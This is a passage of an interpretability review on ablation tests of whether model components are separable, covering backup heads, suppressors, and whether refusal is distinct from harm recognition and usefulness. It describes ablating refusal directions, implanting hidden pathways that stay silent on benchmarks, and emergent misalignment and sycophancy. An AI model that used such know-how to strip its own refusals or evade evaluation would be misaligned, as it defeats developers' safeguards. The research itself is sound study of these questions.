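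*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies knockoffs to the 512 most active sparse features in one layer of a language model with 70 million parameters. The outcome was whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to detect an association doesn't prove there is none. The decoys followed a bell curve, which is a poor match for one of the top features, because it was active on only 5% of sentences and its values were mostly zero. The test also measures only whether features are associated with a review's sentiment, not whether the model uses them or whether they interact.

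### Diamond and DeepROCK

Two methods extend knockoffs to interactions between pairs of inputs. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) trains a network on the real inputs and their decoys together, with a first layer that makes each input compete against its own decoy, and then scores every pair of inputs for interaction. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Diamond, which works with many kinds of model, including transformers and decision trees.

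Ordinary interaction scores fail here because two inputs that are important separately tend to get a high pair score even if their effects simply add. Decoys are unimportant, so pairs containing them rarely score as high and underestimate the number of false findings. DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two individual scores:

corrected score = |sᵢⱼ| ÷ √|sᵢ sⱼ|

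Diamond instead predicts each pair's score from the importance of its members and keeps the part that this prediction leaves unexplained. It then estimates the false discovery rate above a threshold as

(pairs with one decoy − pairs with two decoys) ÷ pairs with no decoy

If 50 real pairs, 14 pairs with one decoy and 4 pairs with two decoys exceed the threshold, about (14 − 4)/50 = 20% of those 50 real pairs are probably false.

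Both papers tested their methods on ten artificial functions, each with 30 inputs, only ten of which affected the output, using 20,000 examples and 20 repetitions. Both methods kept the false discovery rate below the target of 0.2, but only with the correction for individual importance. They tend to overestimate the rate, so they miss some interactions they could report without exceeding the target. Diamond still controlled the rate with badly made decoys, but it found fewer true interactions. Permutation p-values failed to control the rate with either the Benjamini–Hochberg or the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. Benjamini–Yekutieli allows any dependence between valid p-values, so the p-values themselves were probably wrong.

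For five of the six kinds of model tested on real data about gene regulation in fruit flies, three to five of Diamond's top five interactions were already known. None of the top five interactions from either permutation method were already known. But Diamond cannot distinguish a direct interaction from one that arises through a third variable. If heads 1 and 2 interact and heads 2 and 3 interact, Diamond may also report an interaction between heads 1 and 3.

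### From inputs to internal components

These methods train a new model on inputs and decoys. A researcher studying a finished language model can't add decoy heads without changing what is being tested. Making decoys for the heads' natural activations is also difficult, because later heads compute their outputs from those of earlier heads. When a variable is almost determined by the others, its decoy has to be almost identical to it, and the comparison loses statistical power.

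Random ablation can avoid both problems. If the researcher turns each head on or off by a separate coin toss, a second set of tosses, never applied to the model, can serve as decoys because it meets both conditions for knockoffs exactly. The researcher would fit trees to the scores, as in ProxySPEX, with the real and decoy tosses as inputs, and count how often pairs containing a decoy appear to interact.

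This approach would still require that, after the correction for individual importance, pairs of real heads that don't interact score like pairs that include a decoy. Simulations support this for 435 pairs of inputs, but nobody has shown it for half a million pairs of heads. There must also be enough runs to fit the trees, and the important interactions must show up in pairs, since neither method looks for larger sets. Using the false discovery rate also assumes that most pairs don't interact at all. In a language model, nearly every pair may interact slightly, so almost every discovery would count as true, even if the interaction were trivial. The researcher would then have to set a minimum size for an interaction that matters, as in an equivalence test, and estimate how many of the reported pairs exceed it.

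## Why a test can give the wrong verdict

Testing more prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the ablation itself is misleading. In this section, a false positive means judging two groups separable when they depend on each other, and a false negative means judging them dependent when they are separable.

### Backup components

When GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads contribute much of its preference for "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, but the log-odds margin in favour of "Mary" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads had roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating these backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. If the three heads are in group A and the backups are in group B, this is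 close to the OR case described earlier, so ablating one group at a time makes a false positive more likely. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a common standard for judging explanations assumes that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a model with 7 billion parameters by ablating one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score, with its total effect, which includes how later layers respond. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. Another attention layer contributed more, and MLP blocks that normally lower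 the leading answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units, so self-repair doesn't require it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while several models read ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step before the output, because ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream and rescaling then amplifies what is left.

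A total effect much smaller than the direct effect is therefore a warning sign. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each of the other heads twice, once with group A working and once with it off, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when A is off. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablations and 50% for chance. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so general damage alone does not explain the result. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit: in twelve tests covering four types of mechanism, growth was positively correlated with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

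Another check is to hold the suspected backups at their original outputs while ablating group A, so that they can't respond. Doing this to the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

A test that misses backup heads can lead a developer to change the wrong heads. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that the heads that seemed least sensitive were not the safest to fine-tune. Its explanation is that masking one head often fails to disrupt reasoning because other heads compensate.

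### Components that suppress others

Some components work against a behaviour. Suppose group B contains one head that raises the refusal rate by 20 points and another that lowers it by 19. Ablating the whole group lowers the rate by only 1 point, so B passes a 2-point limit even though editing either head alone would change the rate much more. A researcher can detect this by ablating parts of the group separately and checking whether any ablation raises the refusal rate. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated heads one at a time to look for those that suppress refusal in reasoning models.

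Suppression may also explain much of what looks like backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the strength of the core's signal, λ. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

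contribution = constant + γλ

Fifty-two of the components had a negative γ and changed steadily as the signal weakened, which suggests that they always oppose the core's signal and oppose it less when it is weaker. A dormant backup would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then switch on. In Gemma-2-9B, opposition from one neuron lowered the preference for the right answer by 2.1, when the model's total preference was 9.5.

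Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and chose components associated with words about truth and falsity, so the share of suppressors may be very different for other tasks and components. Backup and suppression can also occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M. As they did, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying became almost inactive.

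A suppressor that responds to group A is evidence of dependence even before any ablation. If the suppressor is in group B, the two groups are not independent, even if ablating A changes the final score little or not at all.

### Ablations that create unnatural activations

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Setting it to zero exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing the signal, because zero is 4 below the midpoint, while the normal value for a false statement is only 1 below it. On a true statement, this pushes the model towards "false" much harder than copying in the value from a false statement would. On a false statement, it strengthens the right answer.

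Unnatural activations usually make a false negative more likely, because they disturb later components, but they can also hide damage. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M and found that the correct token's score could rise even when the head had been raising it. The rescaling step must have caused this, because it was the only component after the head.

Interventions on a network's activations can make a mechanism appear where there is none. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs.

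Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell these cases apart. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find exactly which interventions depended on them. The interventions altered activations to change a noun's gender or number, rather than ablating components, and succeeded if the model then chose the matching pronoun or verb.

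Measuring how unusual the altered activation was did not reliably separate successes through a hidden pathway from genuine ones. For pronouns, the distance to the nearest natural activation ranked a hidden-pathway success above a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations vary together, scored between 28% and 82% across models and tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations whose Mahalanobis distance is above 2 and labels them harmful if their effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Under this rule, an unusual activation with a large effect is labeled harmful even if the effect is genuine.

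Liu and Chen did better by restricting each later neuron to its natural range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. Their method scored 82–100% when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 39–70% in the three larger models when all neurons stayed within range and only their combination was unusual.

The results matter most for claims about learned subspaces. Liu and Chen trained a search for a single direction that controls the pronoun. When the model contained hidden pathways of the more visible types, 81–100% of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. But when searches had to avoid the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of their successes on verbs relied on such neurons. A check for out-of-range neurons would also have missed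 nearly all pathways that use unusual combinations.

A simpler check for an ordinary ablation is to repeat it with the least damaging constant as the replacement value, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If a cross-effect almost vanishes with that constant, the original replacement value probably caused the effect.

### General damage

Suppose ablating group A lowers refusal by 60 points because the model can no longer write coherent sentences. A researcher who measures only refusal will mistake A for a refusal module. If they also measure maths, they will find a large drop there too, and may infer a special link between refusal and maths. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* ablated at most 3% of heads when the models had to generate text, because ablating many can make generation collapse.

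A test that compares a circuit only with random groups of components can wrongly suggest that the circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani searched five models for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. For most of their six tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more harm than ablating random components of the same number and type. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 points with one search method and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which a wide range of tasks seem to need. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points.

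Ablating a group should damage its own behaviour more than ablating groups that matter for *other* behaviours does. Excluding shared components from the ablation may not help show this difference. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that one circuit had and another lacked, they usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own. Addition was the exception. Ablating its components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

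Researchers can also compare the overlap between two groups of heads with the overlap expected by chance. Random groups of n₁ and n₂ heads, drawn from N heads, share n₁n₂/N on average, so two groups of 50 from 1,000 would share an average of 2.5. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for groups of heads whose removal produces different language impairments, and reports that the groups share many heads.

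### Scores with no room to move

If a model favors an answer by a wide margin, removing a component that contributes to it may not change the answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, ablating any single head was not enough. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for most of the effect. Single ablations in Qwen-VL still lowered the log-odds margin by 0.2 to 1.7, and counting only changed answers would have missed these effects.

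When a model already scores near chance, its score can't fall much further, which hides any damage. Li and Subramani had this problem with early versions of OLMo-2-1B, because the model was about as accurate as guessing for most of its training.

A floor on the score can also create an interaction. Suppose accuracy on four-choice maths questions is 80%, and ablating either group alone lowers it to 40%. If the losses added, ablating both would lower it to zero, but guessing keeps it at 25%. The interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 25 = 25 points, even if the two groups contribute separately. Measuring the log-odds margin instead of accuracy and ablating each group by smaller amounts can show whether the score's limits caused the interaction.

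### Prompts that miss a dependence

Suppose the refusal group also handles negation. A maths test without questions like "Which of these numbers is not prime?" would not reveal this. Mean ablation also has no effect on a component whose activation is the same on every test prompt, because it replaces that activation with its average over those prompts, which is the same value. Liu and Chen's hidden pathways are an extreme case, since ablating them would change nothing on the benchmark prompts, however much they did elsewhere.

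Such a false positive may not show in the scores. A researcher can check for it by comparing how much the group's activations vary on the test prompts and on a broad sample of text. If they vary much less on the test prompts, the next step is to find the texts that activate the group most strongly and write maths questions that resemble them.

A test can also include the questions that reveal a dependence but dilute the effect by averaging over many others. Suppose 5% of the maths questions are told as stories, and ablating the refusal group lowers accuracy by 30 points on those and not at all on the rest. The average drop is 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point limit. Dilution can cause false negatives too. If a group controls refusal only for requests about cyberattacks, it will look weak in a test on all kinds of harmful requests.

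Some modules may consist of different neurons for different prompts. Li and Subramani found the neurons that mattered for each question and measured what share of them also mattered for at least half of the questions in the same task. The median share was 3.9% for neurons and 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks. Some of this variation may come from the search methods, since the two they used chose largely different neurons for the same task.

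Plotting the effect on each prompt can reveal dilution, because most effects will be near zero and a few will be large. The researcher should then divide the prompts by type and test each type on new examples.

### Calibration on networks of known structure

Even after these checks, researchers don't know how often a test gives the wrong verdict overall. To measure that, they need networks whose structure they already know, which they can get in several ways.

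Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which components carry out each step. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Researchers train other benchmark models so that a chosen circuit performs the task. Liu and Chen instead took ordinary pretrained models and added a small structure they could switch on and off.

Researchers can also train networks on tasks made of independent parts, such as reading two unrelated digits, but the trained network may not be separable. For example, the wiring of the deeper networks that Patil and colleagues trained showed no clear separation before pruning.

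A trial of a modularity test could work as follows:

1. Build 100 networks in which two behaviours use separate components, and 100 in which they share some. In the second set, vary the true cross-effect from just above the chosen limit to 30 points.
2. Include backups, suppressors and shared parts that matter only on some inputs.
3. Have someone who doesn't know which network is which apply the test, with all choices fixed in advance.
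4. Count the dependent networks that the test calls separable (false positives) and the separable ones that it calls dependent (false negatives).

Researchers should report the results separately for each type of dependence, because a test may detect direct connections well but miss every backup. Five errors in 100 networks would give an error rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

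Patil and colleagues come closest to such a trial. They applied their method, which prunes a network and then groups its units, to four logical functions, one of which had no separate modules. They ran it 36 times on each function, with different network sizes and random seeds. Success rates were high when the network was deeper than the function required. In a further 36 runs with two digits, the method found two completely separate modules 33 times, a false-negative rate of 8% (95% interval about 2% to 22%). But the method retrains each network as it prunes, so these figures don't apply to tests on a finished network.

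The trials of the interaction tests Diamond and DeepROCK in the previous section measured false discoveries on functions with known interactions, but those interactions were between inputs. Gong and colleagues checked their search for backups against known answers in only one circuit, where earlier researchers had found the backups by ablation rather than building them in. No published study appears to measure both error rates for a test of whether groups of components in a finished transformer are separable.

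For now, a researcher can calibrate a test on the model in question by adapting Liu and Chen's approach. They would add a small pathway from group A to behaviour 2, adjust it until its cross-effect is slightly above the limit, and check whether the test detects it. Repeating this with many different pathways would estimate the test's false-positive rate for that kind of dependence, though natural dependences may be harder to detect.

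### Checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | Verdict it favours | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating either group does little, but ablating both does a lot | Backups | False positive | Hold the other group at its original outputs |
| Ablating part of a group raises the score | Suppressors | False positive | Ablate the group's members separately |
| The result changes with the replacement value | Unnatural activations | Either | Use the least damaging constant |
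| Every behaviour gets worse | General damage | Either | Compare with groups that matter for other tasks |
| The log-odds margin moves but the answers don't change | Ceiling | False positive | Judge small effects by the margin |
| Accuracy is near chance | Floor | Either | Use easier questions or weaker ablations |
| The group's activations barely vary across the prompts | Prompts too narrow | False positive | Add prompts that activate the group strongly |
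| A few prompts change a lot and the rest don't | Module or dependence limited to some inputs | Either | Test each type of prompt separately |

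## Whether refusal and other safety behaviours are separable

Researchers have tested refusal more than any other safety behaviour, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that a model recognises harm separately from refusing, while others conclude that safety can't be separated from general ability. The studies differ in what they test for separability and in which parts of the model they change and measure, so each bears on only some of the four claims in the first section.

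### Recognising harm and refusing

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mistakes to look for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it accepted lay near the harmless ones it accepted.

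The difference between cluster averages gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request made the models refuse, so refusals alone could not tell the directions apart. The researchers therefore added a question to each request: could it cause harm? The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues give these examples of the results:

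| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words that express refusal. The evidence for the first claim is good. The second is harder to judge because "No" is itself a refusal word. On the cake request, the refusal direction might slightly raise the model's estimate of harm while also pushing it towards "No", which would hide the change. On the bomb request, the refusal direction does reverse the answer, either by promoting the word "No" or by making the request seem safe. Labelling the answers A and B and swapping the labels at random would remove this ambiguity.

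A reader of the online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act on refusal words in a fairly shallow way. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a reasoning model classifying requests. Weakening the model's harmfulness signal made it classify a request as safe, while pushing it away from compliance made it decline the task.

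These results fit a chain in which recognition of harm is the input to refusal. They don't fit the stronger claim that each behaviour depends only on its own group, because adding the harmfulness direction also causes refusals. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) claim a double dissociation between recognition and refusal in three models, but their figures support it only in Llama. When they pushed the models towards a harmful reading of ambiguous prompts, Mistral and Qwen refused 93% and 94% of the prompts they read as harmful, so recognition still led to refusal. Llama refused only 9.5% of such prompts and usually answered them with a warning.

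### How far apart the directions are

Several papers also use the angle between directions as evidence of separation. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so 0.1 is small but larger than chance would usually produce.

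The angle between the two directions depends on the layer and on how researchers define the directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. Wu and colleagues used a different definition and found nearly opposite directions in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and almost unrelated ones in late layers.

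*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. Harm became readable in the middle of the network, while the length of the change accompanying refusal grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. This order also suggests a chain from recognising harm to refusing.

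Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. The directions became much more similar in the trained layers and in later ones. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the separation without changing a model's design, so a developer who relies on the separation would have to test for it again after each round of training.

A model may also have more than one reason to decline. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) compared the usual refusal direction with a direction for recognising that a question has no possible answer. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.087 across 11 models. The models rarely used standard refusal phrases for such questions, even when their activations showed that they had recognised them as unanswerable.

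### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If two directions are perpendicular, projecting one out of an activation leaves the amount along the other unchanged at that layer. It can still change that amount at later layers, because they compute their outputs from the altered activation. Suppose an activation has 2 units along direction μ and 1 unit along a perpendicular direction λ, and the next layer adds half of the μ amount to λ. The amount along λ normally rises to 2, but it stays at 1 if a researcher projects out μ first.

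In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated one of two perpendicular directions that both affected refusal in Gemma 2 2B, and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction reduced the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter standard. Two directions λ and μ are *representationally independent* over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

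cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

cos(h⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(h⁽ˡ⁾ with λ ablated, μ)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the residual stream at layer l. Repeating the ablation at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the missing direction. The test uses a small matrix of effects on internal signals instead of behaviours.

A real network is unlikely to show exact equality, so a researcher who applies the definition has to decide how large a difference to allow. Using cosines also causes a small distortion. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with μ, ablating μ shortens the activation by about 5%, which raises its cosine with every perpendicular direction by about 5% even if no later layer responds. Comparing the dot products h·λ instead would avoid this.

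Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal. They found several in each model they tested, though each additional direction tended to have a weaker effect. The directions' independence is partly a product of the search, which penalised dependence, but it is informative that such directions exist and that each still changes refusal.

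In Gemma 2 2B, refusal also fell further when the researchers ablated more of these directions together, which they take as evidence of separate mechanisms. But the same pattern would appear if the directions were backups for one another or if their contributions added up. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects. The results support several partly independent routes to refusal, and suggest that monitoring or protecting a single refusal direction could miss part of the mechanism. The study doesn't test whether refusal is separable from other behaviours.

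In the same paper's direct test of a cross-effect, ablating the usual refusal direction in seven models lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. With directions chosen partly for their small side effects, the drop was 1.8 to 4.4 points. If the largest acceptable drop were 2 points, only one of the seven models would pass, and only with the more selective direction.

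### A shortcut in guard models

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested components instead of directions. They studied guard models, which check whether another model's response is harmful. Many guards have learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign that a response is safe, so they miss some harmful responses that contain such wording. A guard still needs to recognise real refusals, so the researchers asked whether they could remove the shortcut and keep that ability.

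Researchers trained a mask to find the attention heads and MLP neurons behind a shortcut that made seven guard models miss harmful responses. The mask covered between 0.7% and 8.6% of each model's components. Switching off the masked components reduced the average share of harmful responses missed because of the shortcut from 16.39% to 3.44%. Five of the guard models also label refusals, and their F1 score on this task, which combines missed refusals and false alarms, changed by at most 2.11 points.

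A small change in F1 can hide a larger change in recall. In one guard, WildGuard, F1 rose from 88.5 to 90.2, but the share of real refusals it recognised fell from 98.0% to 93.1%. F1 still rose because fewer false alarms made up for the extra misses. For most of the guards, training also rewarded the mask for preserving normal behaviour on 150 refusals and ordinary answers. The search therefore favoured masks with small side effects, although the researchers measured those effects on a separate dataset.

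The experiment tests half of the claim that each behaviour depends only on its own group of components. Testing the other half would require finding the components that recognise refusals and showing that switching them off leaves the shortcut intact. Feng and colleagues call the two functions partially separable, which seems fair.

### Weight updates that change safety and usefulness together

The strongest evidence against a separate safety module comes from studying model weights. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weight changes that made a model safe define a "safety subspace", as several methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning assume. If they do, a developer could remove the part of any later update that falls inside this subspace to preserve safety.

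For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned model. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in which training had changed the matrix most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on new data, giving an update Δ, and split it:

part inside the subspace = PₖΔ, part outside = (I − Pₖ)Δ

where Pₖ projects onto the top k directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, an update from harmful examples should lie inside it more than an update from mathematics problems does. Across five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the shares inside were similar.

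The researchers used directions chosen at random from the same decomposition and directions from a random matrix as controls. Keeping only the top directions made updates more effective than keeping random ones, whether the update taught mathematics or harmful behaviour. Any change along the top directions seems to have a large effect.

In a more realistic test, the training mixture was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The table shows accuracy on maths problems, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 that another language model assigned. "Half kept" means the researchers kept the part of the update that lies in half of the possible directions.

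| Model | Before fine-tuning | Half kept, top alignment directions | Half kept, random-matrix directions | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

Maths accuracy and harmfulness rise together, and neither choice of directions gives the full benefit without the harm. But the two effects are less evenly matched than the paper's conclusion suggests. Keeping the alignment directions rather than random ones adds 0.12 to the harmfulness score in all three models, but adds 3, 1 and 0 points to maths accuracy, so in the two larger models these directions may matter more for harm than for maths. However, when the researchers removed the top directions instead, accuracy fell faster than with random directions and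 harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

A difference of a few points in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the standard error on this 1,319-problem test is about 1.3 points. To show that safety and usefulness change in proportion, the researchers would need an equivalence test on the difference between the two.

The study also compared the directions of different updates. The harmful update overlapped most with the maths update, whereas one might expect it to overlap most with the alignment update if both changed a common safety mechanism. The study therefore counts against the claim that safety and mathematics each depend on their own subspace of the weights. However, it covers subspaces ranked by the size of a training update, and a small safety mechanism might not be among the largest changes.

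### Cross-effects between kinds of refusal

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, asked whether a model refuses different kinds of request in different ways. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five kinds of request: harmful, deceptive, sexual, copyright-violating and policy-violating. They used 100 requests of each kind and held out a fifth for testing.

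For each request, they compared the activations under an instruction to comply with those under an instruction to follow safety policy. For each category of request, they defined a subspace from the two directions in which these differences varied most. They then projected out one category's subspace and measured the change in the log-odds margin for refusing requests in every category. The table gives the average size of the change in the three smaller models, over the last 12 layers.

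| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The cross-effects are 91% to 96% as large as the effects on the category itself, so these subspaces are not separate modules for separate kinds of refusal. The comparison with random subspaces is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions out of 4,096 contain on average only about 0.05% of an activation's squared length, and removing them hardly changes anything. A better control would remove equally large parts of the activation that are unrelated to refusal.

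In a second dataset, with eight categories, removing Gemma-2-9B's subspace for sexual content lowered the refusal margin by 3.7 to 4.2 in every category. Removing the one for hate and harassment raised it by 0.5 to 0.9 in every category. The effect depended heavily on which subspace the researchers removed and very little on which requests they tested. This is what one would expect if all the categories feed into a single decision to refuse, so it is evidence against one module per topic but compatible with one refusal module for all topics.

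The design probably contributes to this pattern, because an instruction to comply and an instruction to follow policy differ in the general decision as well as in the category. Sharma and colleagues removed the decision-related part before measuring how much the subspaces overlapped, but not before ablating them. The number of directions also matters. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a single direction per category gave an effect of 2.1 on its own category and 1.2 on the others, while three directions gave 4.2 and 5.1.

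The effects were often one-sided. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly changed the refusal of harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspaces for those requests had little effect on the refusal of deceptive ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how close each subspace is to the directions that best track the refusal decision. For example, if an activation lies along the decision direction, projecting out a direction 10° away removes 97% of the decision signal, while projecting out one 80° away removes 3%.

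This explanation is plausible, but the support for it is mixed. According to an appendix, the larger models show the opposite pattern in several cases, with more distant subspaces having larger effects. In the smaller models, the overlap between subspaces only weakly predicted the size of the cross-effects, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.46. The 240 points behind each correlation are far from independent, because they come from 20 ordered pairs of categories, each measured in 12 layers.

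### Sycophancy and deception

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Their test statements covered geography, history, mathematics, science and opinions. In three models, removing the subspace for one topic also changed how readily the model agreed about the others. The subspaces for mathematics and science had much in common, while the subspace for opinions overlapped less with those for the factual topics.

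These experiments compare topics within refusal and topics within sycophancy, but they don't measure whether removing a refusal subspace changes sycophancy. A developer who wants to edit only one of the two would need that test. The experiments don't measure the effect on deception by the model either, because the "deceptive" category consists of users' requests for scams, phishing and misinformation. A model that refuses to write a phishing email could still deceive its user. The drop in TruthfulQA scores in Wollschläger and colleagues' models is somewhat closer to a measure of deception, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats misconceptions, which it can do without deceiving.

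### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley and others, *Nature*, January 2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in areas the training never covered. In the paper's best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

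The broad change in behaviour after training on insecure code is evidence against strict separability. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the training error. If writing insecure code depended only on the weights in group A, the gradient for every weight in group B would be zero, and a behaviour that depended only on group B would stay the same. The behaviours that changed must therefore share some weights with the insecure-code task.

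Refusal and other safety behaviours might share only a small part of the network. Suppose one module sets how cooperative the model is towards its user, and many others take its output as input. Training on insecure code could change that module alone and still affect almost everything the model does. The network would still be modular in the sense that its parts form a chain, but a developer who tested only the code-writing part would miss the risk to its other behaviour.

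Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more. They suggest, but have not tested, that fine-tuning a model to accept one kind of harmful request might weaken the refusal signal that all kinds share. This could explain why a model starts to comply with other harmful requests, but not why it gives malicious answers to innocent questions.

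### How both sets of findings can be right

A direction in activation space and a weight update are different objects. A direction describes where a signal passes at one point in the network, but the weights that compute the signal may also do many other things. To recognise a request for a weapon, for example, a model has to understand the sentence, and it uses many of the same weights to understand a maths problem. The subspaces also differ in size. Zhao and colleagues used a single direction at a time, while the smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested had 1% of the directions, or 35 in a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns.

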